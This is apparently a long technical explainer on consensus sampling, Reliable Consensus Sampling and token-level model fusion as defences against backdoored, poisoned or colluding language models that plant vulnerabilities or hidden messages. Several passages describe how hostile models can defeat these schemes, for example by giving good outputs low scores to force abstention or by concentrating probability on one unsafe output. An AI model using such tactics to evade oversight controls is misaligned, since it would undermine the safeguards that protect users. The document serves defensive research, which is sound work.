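The correct setting is s = 3. At s = 2, the two models with the backdoor give every safe output its two smallest scores, so the system never answers. At s = 4, the four smallest scores for D are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is one quarter, and a third of the answers contain the backdoor.

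If the two unsafe models had written different unsafe outputs, each output would have had four scores of zero, and the system would never have accepted either at s = 4. Setting s one too high is therefore harmless in this case unless the models are unsafe for the same reason or have the same owner. With s = k, the system accepts whatever any model writes, so even differing unsafe outputs can get through.

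Raising s from 3 to 4 cuts abstention from 30% to 2%, so a deployer who looked only at abstention would prefer 4, which is the wrong setting. A hostile supplier could exploit this by having its models give low scores to good outputs. The system would then abstain often, tempting the deployer to raise s until the hostile models' own outputs can pass.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* tests this error in simulation. Because nobody knows the true number of safe models, the paper sets s to the smallest possible majority, which it calls the weakest security assumption. (This is the weakest assumption that keeps the limit on abstention, but the risk bound needs even less.) At least s models were safe in one set of trials, and only s − 1 were safe in another.

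Consensus sampling abstained on 71.8% of requests in the first set and 72.5% in the second, while the share of all requests answered by a safe model fell from 20.4% to 15.8%. Safe models therefore wrote about 72% of the answers in the first set and 58% in the second, a drop that was barely visible in the abstention rate.

These shares probably overstate the harm, because the safe models may have been just as likely to write some of the other answers. Still, they show the direction of the effect at an almost constant abstention rate.

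The change was sharper in real language models, though under a different rule. Narang and colleagues combined four models, one to three of which had been trained on bad medical advice. Their rule worked token by token and required a quorum of three models to support each token. It weighted each token by its third-highest score from the four models, which is also its second-lowest, so the rule resembles consensus sampling with s = 2.

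With one badly trained model, 1 of 80 answers contained bad advice. With two, 13 did, and with three, 36 did (45%). Only the case with three breaks the assumption that two models are safe. The 13 bad answers with two badly trained models show that token-level rules can fail even when the assumption holds. Unlike consensus sampling, these rules rescale the scores at every token.

### The number of rounds and the acceptance rule

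Limiting R reduces the risk factor and also limits how much of a secret message an answer can carry. Kalai and colleagues prove that this is at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond anything the safe models would reveal anyway. Hostile models can only influence which of R safe draws the system returns, or whether it abstains, so there are R + 1 possible outcomes. A single round allows 1 bit, because the system either answers or abstains. Three rounds allow 2 bits, 22 rounds about 4.5, and 1,000 rounds about 10.

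This limit grows slowly, so a deployer mainly worried about a long hidden message can use many rounds. The factor R matters more for planted vulnerabilities, where one bad output is enough to cause harm.

Kalai and colleagues describe another way to answer more often without adding rounds. The deployer multiplies each acceptance probability by 2^L, capping the result at 1. The risk factor becomes 2^L × R, and up to L more bits can leak.

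In the four-output example with s = 2, setting L = 1 and R = 3 gives a factor of 6, the same as six ordinary rounds. The two systems compare as follows.

| System | Requests with no answer | Requests answered with D | Average number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three rounds with L = 1 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Six ordinary rounds | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.1 |

The first system is faster but returns D more often, because D's acceptance probability doubles while those of A and B can rise only from 0.75 and 0.60 to 1. The gain in speed can be much larger when the models rarely agree. With L = 10, one round can replace up to about a thousand rounds.

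The paper argues that such a large factor is acceptable because the bound is pessimistic. An adversary who doesn't know the safe models' distributions may be unable to place its unsafe outputs where those models support them. The paper compares this with differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, which often works well in practice at settings where its formal guarantee is weak.

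That argument is convincing for a pool of private models but much weaker for a pool of commercial or openly published ones, because the adversary can query those too and find out which vulnerabilities they occasionally write by accident.

### A procedure for choosing both numbers

The deployer can choose R first, from the risk alone, and then see which values of s give a useful system:

1. State the largest acceptable probability of an unsafe output on one request.
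2. Set an upper limit on the risk of a model that counts as safe.
3. Divide the first number by the second and round down. The result is the largest permitted R.
4. With this R, measure how often the system abstains for each value of s.
5. Choose the smallest s at which the system answers often enough, provided that it's no larger than the number of models the deployer can defend as safe.

Suppose the company that wants password-reset code will accept a backdoor in one request out of 100,000 and believes that a safe model would write one at most once in a million. It can then use up to 10 rounds. It has five models, and its records on suppliers and training data support the claim that at least three are safe. Its measurements, again invented, are as follows.

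| s | Acceptance mass Z | Abstention with R = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% |

If answering half the requests is enough, the company should choose s = 3. The risk among the answers is then at most one in a million divided by 0.08, or 12.5 in a million. If it needs answers to 90% of requests, only s = 4 or s = 5 will do, and it can't justify either. Raising s to 4 would produce the answers but wouldn't improve the evidence for a fourth safe model. The company should instead change the pool, ask for shorter outputs or use the system for a narrower task.

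Step 2 is the hardest. For a hidden message, the limit can be calculated. If a decoder turns honest outputs into all 40-bit messages equally often, a safe model produces any particular message about once in a trillion outputs. If the company accepts a risk of one in a billion, it could use about 1,000 rounds.

For planted vulnerabilities, the company has to justify its risk estimate by argument, since tests of ordinary size can't establish a risk of one in a million. For jailbreaks, the calculation may rule out the method. With the 5% jailbreak rate that Kalai and colleagues mention and an acceptable risk of 1%, step 3 gives R = 0, which means the system always abstains.

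Step 4 doesn't require a separate experiment for each s, because the same candidates and scores give an estimate of Z for every s.

The company should calculate the abstention rate for each prompt before averaging over prompts. Suppose Z is 0.5 on half the prompts and zero on the rest. Using the average Z of 0.25 gives an estimate of 6% abstention after 10 rounds, but the system abstains on half of all requests.

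Among the settings in which the system answers often enough, step 5 chooses the smallest s because it relies on the fewest safe models. The deployer can't compare these settings by realised risk without knowing what is unsafe. Although s = 2 beat s = 1 in the earlier example, the requirement to answer often enough addresses this by excluding settings where Z is tiny and most rounds end in rejection.

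### Two experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling in a synthetic setting and with an image model. In both cases the harm was a hidden message, which the experimenters could recognise with certainty.

The synthetic test used 64-bit strings, hidden messages of 1 to 16 bits, and 20,000 trials per setting. It can reveal programming errors and show how far the realised risk falls below the risk bound, but the bound is a theorem, so the test can't cast doubt on it.

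Suppose two honest sources choose every 64-bit string equally often, and a hostile third source chooses only among strings that decode to an m-bit secret. An honest source produces the secret by chance with probability 2^−m, so the bound on the probability that the system outputs it is R × 2^−m. For an 8-bit secret and R = 4, this is 1.6%. With s = 2, the actual rate is 0.73%, slightly less than half the bound, because the system usually stops before the fourth round. With R = 1, the rate equals the bound. The hostile source cannot raise these rates further, even though every string it produces carries the secret.

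The length of the message determines how informative 20,000 trials are. For a 1-bit message, the bound reaches 100% at R = 2, so it rules nothing out. For a 16-bit message, an honest source produces the secret on average once in 65,536 strings. With one round, the expected number of successes in 20,000 trials is at most 0.3, so a count of zero would be likely even if the realised risk were at the bound. Messages of intermediate length give the most informative comparison.

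The image test used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token and can therefore score them. Two of the three sources were honest copies of the model, and the third hid a message in every image. In this test, the system never returned an image with a hidden message. As noted in the previous section, it abstained on 37% of the 30 prompts with one round and on none with four.

The hostile source was about as simple as possible, putting all its probability on one prepared image per prompt. The honest sources gave that exact image a negligible probability, so the system had almost no chance of accepting it. Almost any other rule that compared the three scores would also have rejected it.

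A more capable adversary would spread its probability over many images the honest model could plausibly produce, as Zamir's keyed sampler does with text. The theorem also covers this adversary, but the experiment does not test it.

The system may also still abstain occasionally, even though it answered all 30 prompts. At the expected abstention rate of 6%, about two prompts should go unanswered after four rounds, but the chance of seeing none is about one in seven.

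## What to do when no output is accepted

With five models, s = 3 and ten rounds, the company that wants password-reset code had an acceptance mass of 0.08, so all ten rounds fail on 43% of its requests. When that happens, it can return nothing, run more rounds, accept candidates more readily, pass the request to a person or a trusted model, or return a rejected candidate.

Abstaining is different from refusing. "I can't help with that" is an ordinary output, and if most of the models decline a dangerous request in those words, consensus sampling can accept that refusal. The system abstains when the models give too little support to each other's outputs, which can happen even when the request is harmless. A draw can also fail, for example if a model runs out of time while writing, in which case Kalai and colleagues have the system draw again. Both guarantees still hold as long as the overlap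 counts only real outputs.

A fallback runs only after all R rounds fail, so its risk counts only in those cases. In the table, ε is the average risk of the s safest models, and a = (1 − Z)^R is the probability that all R rounds fail.

| After R failed rounds | Bound on the risk of one request |
| --- | --- |
| Return nothing | R × ε |
| Run M more rounds | (R + M) × ε |
| Continue until a candidate passes | ε / Z |
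| Run M more rounds with acceptance loosened by 2^L | (R + 2^L × M) × ε |
| Hand over to a person or a trusted model | R × ε + a × (risk of that person or model) |
| Return a rejected candidate | R × ε + a × ρ, where ρ is the risk of the forced choice and can be close to 1 |

Kalai and colleagues prove the bounds for returning nothing, for continuing without limit, and for a system that loosens acceptance in every round. The other bounds follow from adding the risks of each stage.

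### Returning nothing

Adam Kalai said in his talk that abstaining is not the worst way for the system to fail. This is clearly right for password-reset code, because a developer who gets no function can write one, but would probably install a function with a hidden backdoor.

The bound of R × ε assumes that the request ends after R rounds. If a user submits the same prompt three times and the system runs three rounds each time, the bound becomes 9ε. Many programs retry automatically when they get no answer, which can remove the limit on rounds without anyone deciding to. The company should therefore count rounds across repeated requests, or record which prompts the system abstained on and abstain again if they are resubmitted. The risks still add up if the user rewords the prompt.

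### More rounds, and the best possible rule

Ten more rounds would cut the company's abstention rate from 43% to 19%, but would raise the bound from 10 to 20 in a million, twice what the company was willing to accept. The rejected candidates' acceptance probabilities give some indication of whether more rounds are worth trying. Another ten rounds have a fair chance of success if those probabilities averaged 0.05, but will almost certainly fail if they averaged one in a million.

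A cleverer rule wouldn't help in the worst case, because no rule that always answers can guarantee a risk factor below 1/Z using only the models' probabilities (see the previous section). Kalai and colleagues give a short proof of this.

Take a fixed prompt and a rule that returns output y with probability q(y). For any set S of s models, compare q(y) with the mean probability that the models in S give y. The rule's worst-case risk factor is the largest ratio that any output and any set S can produce. For a given output, the set with the lowest scores produces the largest ratio, and the mean of those scores is g(y). So

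worst-case risk factor = the largest value of q(y) / g(y) over all outputs y.

Now suppose the rule never abstains, so the values of q(y) add up to 1. The values of g(y) add up to Z. If every ratio q(y) / g(y) were below 1/Z, every q(y) would be below g(y) / Z, and the values of q(y) would add up to less than 1. So at least one ratio must be 1/Z or more. The ratios all stay at or below 1/Z only if q(y) = g(y) / Z for every output, which is the distribution consensus sampling gives with unlimited rounds.

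If Z = 0, every output has probability zero under at least s models. Whatever output the rule returns, those s models could be the safe ones and the output could be unsafe, so the factor is infinite.

The four-output example has Z = 0.455, so no rule that always answers can have a factor below 2.2. The median rule has a factor of 2.5, even though it returns D less often than consensus sampling with unlimited rounds does (1.25% of the time compared with 2.2%). It does worse on B, which it returns 25% of the time. Models 2 and 3 write B with probabilities 0.20 and 0, an average of 0.10. If those two were the safe models and B were the unsafe output, the median rule would have 2.5 times their average risk. Another rule can therefore beat consensus sampling in one case, but the theorem implies that it must do worse in another, and the deployer can't tell which case applies.

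The result also applies to rules that sometimes abstain. Halving the probability of every output halves the risk factor, so a rule that answers a fraction b of requests has a factor of at least b/Z. Consensus sampling achieves this minimum for every R. In the example, it answers 45.5% of requests with a factor of 1 after one round, 70% with a factor of 1.5 after two, and 84% with a factor of 1.8 after three. Kalai and colleagues call this Pareto optimal, meaning no other rule can abstain less often without a higher worst-case factor.

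To do better than this, a deployer needs either a pool of models with more overlap or information that the probabilities don't contain, such as a good reason to trust one particular model.

### Loosening the acceptance rule

The slack parameter L, which multiplies each acceptance probability by 2^L up to a maximum of 1, saves time but moves the system off this frontier. In a single round, the loosened system returns y with probability

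min(f(y), 2^L × g(y)),

where f(y) is the mean of all k scores. Outputs that many models support soon reach the maximum, f(y), and gain nothing more from a larger L. Outputs that only one model supports keep gaining. The four-output example gives these results:

| L | Chance that a round returns something | Share of answers that are D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.455 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.8% |
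| 3 | 0.77 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 31% |

At L = 5 the system accepts every output, which is the same as picking a model at random. Running additional ordinary rounds would have left D's share at 2.2%. Three rounds with L = 1 have a worst-case factor of 2.75. Six ordinary rounds produce an answer about as often, with a worst-case factor of 2.14.

Slack can't help if the models have no overlap, because 2^L times zero is zero. No value of L would produce an answer from the three models that each word their answer about the capital of Australia differently.

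A deployer who is short of time can use the slack only in the last round. With three ordinary rounds followed by one round with L = 2, the factor is at most 3 + 4 = 7, and requests on which the models agree will usually get an answer before the loosened round.

### A person or a trusted model

A fallback from outside the pool can beat the 1/Z limit. Suppose the company has a small model that it trusts to write a vulnerable function at most once in a million times. If it runs up to ten rounds and uses this model when none of them produces an accepted output, the risk is at most 10 + 0.43 = 10.43 in a million, and every request gets an answer. Continuing until a candidate passes also answers every request, but the bound on the risk is then 12.5 in a million. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't account for the company's trust in a specific model.

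The drawback is that the small model writes 43% of the answers. Its weakness is useful here, as it was for increasing overlap, but guards only against deliberate harm. A weak model may write insecure code by accident more often than a strong one. The company should measure the small model's error rate on the requests that caused the system to abstain, since those may be harder than average.

Hostile models can also influence which requests reach the fallback by giving low scores to good answers. The overlap among a safe majority limits how often they can do this, but where that overlap is small, a hostile supplier could send almost every request on a chosen topic to the fallback. The fallback therefore has to be safe enough to handle all those requests alone.

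The fallback should also start from the original prompt, without access to the rejected candidates, which are worse than ordinary draws. In the four-output example, D makes up 31% of all draws but 54% of the rejected ones, because the system has already removed many of the good outputs. A person who picks the best-looking candidate cannot spot a well-hidden message, and a trusted model that merges the candidates may copy the harmful part. If the fallback has no access to the candidates, hostile models can influence only whether it runs. The limit of log₂(R + 1) bits on hidden messages still holds, because it already includes abstention among the R + 1 possible outcomes.

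Passing requests to a person works the same way but is practical only if few requests need it. At the company's abstention rate, a person would have to write 43 of every 100 functions.

### Returning a rejected candidate

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), which answers every request by choosing among the rejected candidates. The proof and figures discussed here come from the paper's first version, released in December 2025. The abstract of the version published in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, makes the same claims.

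RCS begins with R ordinary rounds of consensus sampling and stores each rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If every round fails, it continues as follows:

1. Keep the s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are no more than s.
2. For each of these, add up its k − s largest scores.
3. Return the candidate with the largest sum.

The researchers reason that colluding models can get a safe output rejected by giving it a score near zero. Those scores will be among the s smallest, which step 2 ignores, so they no longer count against the output.

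Step 2 stops hostile models from blocking outputs but lets them promote their own. Up to k − s models can be hostile, so every score in the sum may come from a hostile model. With three models and s = 2, the sum is just the highest score. Consensus sampling protects the user by discounting an output that one model rates far above the others, but RCS ends by searching for such an output.

Suppose k = 3, s = 2 and R = 2, the two safe models share no outputs, and the hostile model puts probability 1 on an unsafe output D that neither safe model would ever write. The acceptance mass is zero, so the system rejects both candidates, and RCS keeps both because s = 2. If either is D, its score of 1 wins, provided that neither safe model also puts all its probability on a single output. The chance that at least one of the two draws comes from the hostile model is

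1 − (2/3)² = 5/9.

RCS therefore returns D on 56% of requests. Picking a model at random would return it on 33%, and ordinary consensus sampling would never return it.

More rounds can make this worse. In an earlier example, two safe models had only output D in common and each wrote it 1% of the time, while a third model always wrote it. D is the only candidate with an acceptance probability above zero, so it always survives step 1, and it also has the highest score. RCS therefore returns D whenever any model draws it, which happens on 71% of requests with three rounds and 98% with ten.

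The forced choice also does badly when the models agree fairly well. In the four-output example with three rounds, RCS returns D on about 11% of requests if it counts repeated candidates separately. Running ordinary rounds until a candidate passes also answers every request, but returns D on only 2.2%.

### The term that the proof drops

The researchers derive a correct bound for RCS:

risk ≤ R × ε + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

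They then discard the second term as negligible. In cryptography, a negligible term shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as a chosen security parameter grows. They argue that Z is positive because the safe models are a majority and give every output some probability. If Z is positive, (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially because R grows with the security parameter.

This works if Z stays above some fixed value, but a positive Z can be extremely small. If Z is one in a million and R is 100, then (1 − Z)^R is 0.9999. Longer outputs tend to lower Z, so there may be no fixed value that Z stays above for every prompt.

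R is also limited, because the paper's final guarantee, a risk of at most k × ε plus the negligible term, requires R to be no larger than k. With five models, the system can run only five rounds. For (1 − Z)⁵ to fall below one in a million, Z would have to be at least 0.94, which requires the models to be almost identical.

The optimality theorem leads to the same conclusion. A rule that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, so if Z is 0.01, no such rule can guarantee a factor below 100. A pool of three models then can't meet the claimed factor of 3 unless the dropped term accounts for the difference.

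RCS makes a forced choice exactly when consensus sampling would abstain, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the paper's simulation, consensus sampling abstained on 72% to 83% of requests on average, so the dropped term can be large.

### What the simulation measured

This is the simulation with real and altered Qwen models from earlier sections. The researchers used prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests, varied the number of models and rounds, and repeated the experiments 8,000 times. Their main measure, the safe rate, is the share of final responses that came from a safe model, whatever those responses contained.

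They report that abstentions lower the safe rate, which implies that the rate is a share of all requests. If so, subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of requests that an unsafe model answered.

| Condition | Method | Safe model answered | Unsafe model answered | No answer | Unsafe models' share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 28% |
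| Unsafe minority | RCS | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% | 17% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Half unsafe | RCS | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 19% |
| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 91% |
| Collusion | RCS | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 32% |

Much of the improvement in the safe rate comes from answering more requests. If returning no answer counts as safe, as it does in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, RCS is the riskier method in all three conditions. When a minority of the models are unsafe, RCS raises the share of requests answered by an unsafe model from 7.8% to 17.1%. But when a request does get an answer, that answer is less likely to come from an unsafe model under RCS (17%) than under the other method (28%).

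Surprisingly, that second comparison favours RCS. RCS starts with the same rounds as consensus sampling, so its additional safe answers must come from the forced choices. When a minority of the models were unsafe, consensus sampling abstained on 71.8% of requests, and forcing a choice on those requests added 62.5 percentage points of safe answers. About 87% of the forced answers therefore came from safe models, compared with 72% of the answers that passed the ordinary test.

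This could happen if the simulated unsafe models spread their probability more thinly than the safe ones, since the forced choice favours high scores. A real adversary could easily concentrate its probability on one output instead, as in the 5/9 example. The simulation would then be weak evidence of how RCS would perform against an attacker who knows the rule.

### The case for always answering

The researchers defend their aim in an appendix. They accept that abstaining can prevent unsafe responses, but argue that a deployed system must also do ordinary work in fields such as mathematics, medicine and programming, where users need usable answers to prompts nobody anticipated. This is a serious objection to consensus sampling as it stands. A system that answers 28% of requests is of little use for most work, and people who get no answer may turn to a single unprotected model. In the simulation,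 the forced answers were better than that alternative. When safe models have only a bare majority in a large pool, a randomly chosen model is unsafe almost half the time.

The paper also describes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or make the forced choice. The researchers say that this gives up some safety for efficiency. The safe rate does fall, because the system answers fewer requests, but the risk of an unsafe output also falls, because the coin halves the dropped term. In the example with no overlap, the system would output D on 28% of requests instead of 56%.

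A trusted fallback also answers every request, and the deployer can estimate its risk in advance, so the need for an answer is not by itself a reason to use RCS. A forced choice makes more sense where someone can check the result independently. A mathematician who asks for a formal proof can run it through a proof checker and lose only some time if the proof is wrong. The password-reset company has no such check for a backdoor, so it should abstain or use the trusted model.

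## Combining models token by token

Consensus sampling accepts or rejects complete outputs, so a single disputed phrase can cost the user the whole answer. Token-level rules check for agreement while the models write:

1. Give every model the prompt and the text so far.
2. Get each model's probability for every possible next token.
3. Combine these probabilities into one distribution.
4. Draw a token from it, add the token to the text and repeat until the draw gives the token that ends the output.

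Narang and colleagues combined two copies of a model, one that began its answers with "Eagle:" and one that began them with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on every request. A token-level rule only has to avoid the prefixes, which it does by picking a different first token that both copies give at least a little probability. After that, the copies mostly agree.

### What it costs to always continue

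A system can draw the next token from model 1 and accept it with probability min(1, p_2 / p_1), as in speculative decoding. The chance of accepting a draw is then the token overlap. If the system stopped at the first rejection, it would finish only about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of 500-token answers when the overlap is 0.99 at every position.

Token-level rules instead draw again until a token passes. This has the same effect as renormalising, which means dividing the shared probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. The system then finishes every answer, but each division by 0.99 makes the surviving tokens about 1% more likely, including unsafe ones. Over 500 tokens these increases multiply to

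(1 / 0.99)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 152.

If Z_t is the probability that the models share at position t, then for an output y of T tokens

q(y) ≤ (smallest p_i(y)) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T).

This holds because the product of the smallest token probabilities can't exceed the product for any one model. With Z_t = 0.99 throughout, the risk is at most 152 times that of the safest model, whereas the factor for consensus sampling is R at any length. The figure of 152, like the other results below calculated from invented numbers, doesn't come from any of the papers.

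An overlap of 0.99 may be optimistic. Vyas and colleagues measured an average log₂(1/overlap) of 0.228 bits per token for two small models trained in the same way. At that rate, the factor for 500 tokens would be 2¹¹⁴, which is too large to give useful protection against planted vulnerabilities.

A single token can cause most of the increase in risk. Suppose two safe models agree on every token of a password function except the name of the hashing method. Model 1 writes "bcrypt" 99% of the time, model 2 writes "argon2" 99% of the time, and each writes the insecure "md5" the other 1%. Only "md5" has nonzero probability under both models, so renormalising raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

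A deployer can limit the damage by keeping a running product of the Z_t and abstaining when it falls below 1/R. The risk is then at most R times that of the safest model. But with an overlap of 0.99 per token and R = 10, the system could write only 229 tokens before abstaining. No rule can avoid this trade-off completely. By the theorem from the previous section, any rule that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, however it chooses its tokens.

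### Five ways to combine the probabilities

Let p_i(v) be the probability that model i assigns to token v, given the text so far. Each rule below calculates a score for every token and then divides each score by the total.

| Rule | Score of token v |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (p_1(v) + ... + p_k(v)) / k |
| Geometric mean | (p_1(v) × ... × p_k(v))^(1/k) |
| Minimum | smallest p_i(v) |
| Base-relative minimum | p_0(v) plus the smallest change that all the models agree on |
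| Quorum | Q-th largest p_i(v) |

The base-relative minimum is for models fine-tuned from the same base model, whose probability for v is p_0(v). If every model raises this probability, or every model lowers it, the rule applies the smallest of their changes to p_0(v). If some raise it and others lower it, the score stays at p_0(v).

Here is an invented example with three fine-tuned models, of which model 3 is hostile. The quorum is Q = 2.

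| | bcrypt | argon2 | md5 (unsafe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.617 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Geometric mean | 0.712 | 0.197 | 0.091 |
| Minimum | 0.873 | 0.079 | 0.048 |
| Base-relative minimum | 0.573 | 0.375 | 0.052 |
| Quorum | 0.659 | 0.297 | 0.044 |

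The arithmetic and geometric means both keep part of model 3's preference for "md5". Narang and colleagues show why with two models. If one model multiplies a token's base probability by 1 + δ and the other leaves it unchanged, the arithmetic mean multiplies it by 1 + δ/2. The geometric mean multiplies it by at least √(1 + δ), because the geometric means of all tokens add up to at most 1, so dividing by their total can't lower any of them.

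If one of two models is changed to make a token 100 times as likely as the other model does, the arithmetic mean makes it 50.5 times as likely and the geometric mean at least 10 times. Adding unchanged models shrinks this increase but doesn't remove it. With nine unchanged models and one changed model, the factors are 10.9 and at least 1.6. Taking the minimum keeps the token's score at its base value, though renormalising may still raise its final probability.

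Narang and colleagues derived this result to test a common training method, which penalises a new model for differing from any of several reference models. On its own, the penalty leads to one of the two means, depending on the direction in which it measures the difference, so it doesn't remove a fault that only one reference model has.

The minimum does slightly worse than the quorum in the table because model 3 alone can also suppress good tokens. It gives "argon2" a probability of only 0.05, and renormalising distributes the lost probability among the other tokens, including "md5".

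The two minimum rules also differ in how much they raise the probability of a token that the models agree on. In one of Narang and colleagues' examples, two models raise a token's probability from 0.10 to at least 0.38, and no other token has a nonzero probability under both. The minimum makes that token certain, while the base-relative minimum raises its probability to only about 0.30. The base-relative rule is more cautious, but it relies on the base model being safe, so it does not protect against a backdoor that every fine-tuned copy has inherited from the base model.

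### How the quorum relates to the subset size

The Q-th largest of k scores is also the (k − Q + 1)-th smallest. A quorum of Q therefore corresponds to a subset size of

s = k − Q + 1

in the version of consensus sampling that uses only the s-th smallest score. With four models, unanimity (Q = 4) corresponds to s = 1, and a quorum of three corresponds to s = 2. A larger quorum is stricter, whereas a larger s is more permissive. If s models are safe, at most k − s = Q − 1 are hostile, which is one too few to form a quorum.

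The scores correspond, but the risk bound doesn't carry over. When s is 2 or more, a token-level rule can combine the unsafe parts of several safe models. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and each model starts by either writing "Sure" or refusing. After "Sure", it either gives the harmful instructions or changes the subject.

| | Writes "Sure" | Gives instructions after "Sure" | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
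| Model 1 (safe) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model 2 (safe) | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Model 3 (hostile) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quorum of two | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Model 1 supplies the second vote for "Sure", and model 2 supplies the second vote for the instructions. The system gives the instructions 99.8% of the time, although each safe model does so only 0.1% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 3 would return them at most 0.3% of the time. The scores in this example already add up to 1 at each position, so a running product of the totals would stay at 1 and not reveal the problem.

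Real models can also start an answer one way and continue it another. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) mix the probabilities of a model known to be safe into those of a less safe model for only the first few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, doing this for three tokens raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 30.4% to 92.7%. When they did it for six tokens with a mathematics model, the model began by refusing but then gave the harmful answer, so they increased the number to twenty.

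A deployer could restore the bound by using the token-level rule only to propose answers. Let q(y) be the probability that the rule gives the complete answer y, and g(y) the mean of the s smallest whole-output scores, as before. The system returns y with probability min(1, c × g(y) / q(y)) and otherwise abstains. It therefore returns each y with probability at most c × g(y), so its risk is at most c times the average risk of the s safest models. This check needs no further model calls, since the system already has every token probability. However, it brings back abstention, and Narang and colleagues' experiments don't include the check.

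### Accounting for the text so far

Unlike the rules above, CP-Fuse takes into account which model has contributed most to the text. Abad and colleagues developed it in 2024 for copyright protection. It combines two models whose training data contain different protected works.

The looser form of CP-Δ, applied one token at a time, is the equally weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. It can reproduce a passage that only one model has memorised. Once the first half of the passage is in the context, the other model may give each next word a high enough probability for the copying to continue.

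CP-Fuse changes the weights at every position:

log p(v) = α × log p_1(v) + β × log p_2(v) + a constant.

For each model, the method measures how much more probable the text, including the next token, is on average under the combined system than under that model. It then searches a grid of values for α and β to minimise the larger of the two differences. If the text so far is more probable under model 1, either the next token makes the text's log-probabilities under the two models equal on average, or the system draws the token from model 2 alone. This makes it hard for the system to continue a passage that only model 1 has memorised.

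Abad and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning pairs of models on separate sets of 3,000 examples until the models had memorised them. CP-Fuse made the longest exact copies more than 25 times shorter. The token-level version of CP-Δ often produced copies 4 to 7 times longer than CP-Fuse's. On Python code, a plagiarism detector gave CP-Δ's output a score of at least 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.03 for CP-Fuse. CP-Fuse's code still passed about as many tests as the original models' code.

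The ratio is more reliable than the separate lengths, because an earlier version of the paper, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024), gives the same CP-Δ lengths but with the code and mathematics tasks swapped.

CP-Fuse is a poor choice if one of the models may be hostile. Suppose model 1 is safe, model 2 is hostile, and the text so far is a thousand times more probable under model 1. CP-Fuse then gives model 2 more weight, and model 2 can insert a token that model 1 would almost never write. A hostile model can therefore gain control of a later token by giving harmless text a low probability. This balancing works for copyright because neither model is hostile and they differ only in what they have memorised.

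### Training one model on what several agree on

Running every model for every token is expensive. Narang and colleagues avoid this cost after deployment with Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, published in July 2026. It is for a developer who has datasets for the same task from several sources and suspects that some also teach unwanted behaviour. The developer takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of one base model, called a teacher, on each source's data.
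2. Have the teachers answer the prompts from all the sources together, using a token-level rule.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, on these answers.

Users then need only the student. The method assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one, so every source can be faulty as long as the faults differ.

Narang and colleagues tested it in three settings.

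| Unwanted behaviour | Teachers | Wanted behaviour in the student | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Eagle:" or "Topaz:" at the start | 2 | 94.1% of answers ended with a joke | 0 of 320 answers |
| Hidden preference for pandas or eagles | 2 | 86.2% of answers ended with a joke | 0.55 percentage points above the base model, for pandas only |
| Bad medical advice | 4 | 86.4–87.5% accuracy at identifying what users want | 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

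In the first setting, the student learned from answers that the minimum rule produced. The teachers themselves, combined by that rule, ended 305 of 320 answers with a joke, and the student ended 301 that way. (The test only checked for a final line beginning with "Joke:", not whether it was funny.)

The second setting used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers gave a model a hidden preference for one animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that mentioned the animal, so inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the preference. They then trained a teacher on the remaining sequences along with examples of the jokes. The teachers, combined by the base-relative rule, named eagles 1.56 percentage points more often than the base model, and pandas slightly less often. The student named pandas 0.55 points more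 often than the base model, and eagles slightly less often.

The medical setting is closer to practical use. All four teachers learned to identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, from a short request. One, two or three of them also learned to give bad medical advice, while the rest learned to give good advice. The base model identified the right intent only 65.8% of the time, so the student kept what the training was meant to teach.

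Simpler methods also kept the skill but passed on more of the harm. A single model trained on the pooled data gave bad advice in 21%, 24% and 43% of medical answers as the number of bad teachers rose from one to three. When the changes to the teachers' weights were averaged instead, the corresponding rates were 6%, 24% and 36%.

The student did well even with three bad teachers because the base-relative rule changes a token's score only when all the teachers agree. If one good teacher doesn't raise the probability of a harmful token, the token's score stays at its base value, and the base model gave bad advice in only 1 of 80 answers. Because the method relies on a shared base model, it is less suitable for combining models from independent suppliers, which don't have one.

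The evidence is also limited in size and variety. The medical test used 16 prompts with five answers each, and another language model judged the answers. Teachers given the same kind of medical data were trained on identical examples and differed only in the random seed.

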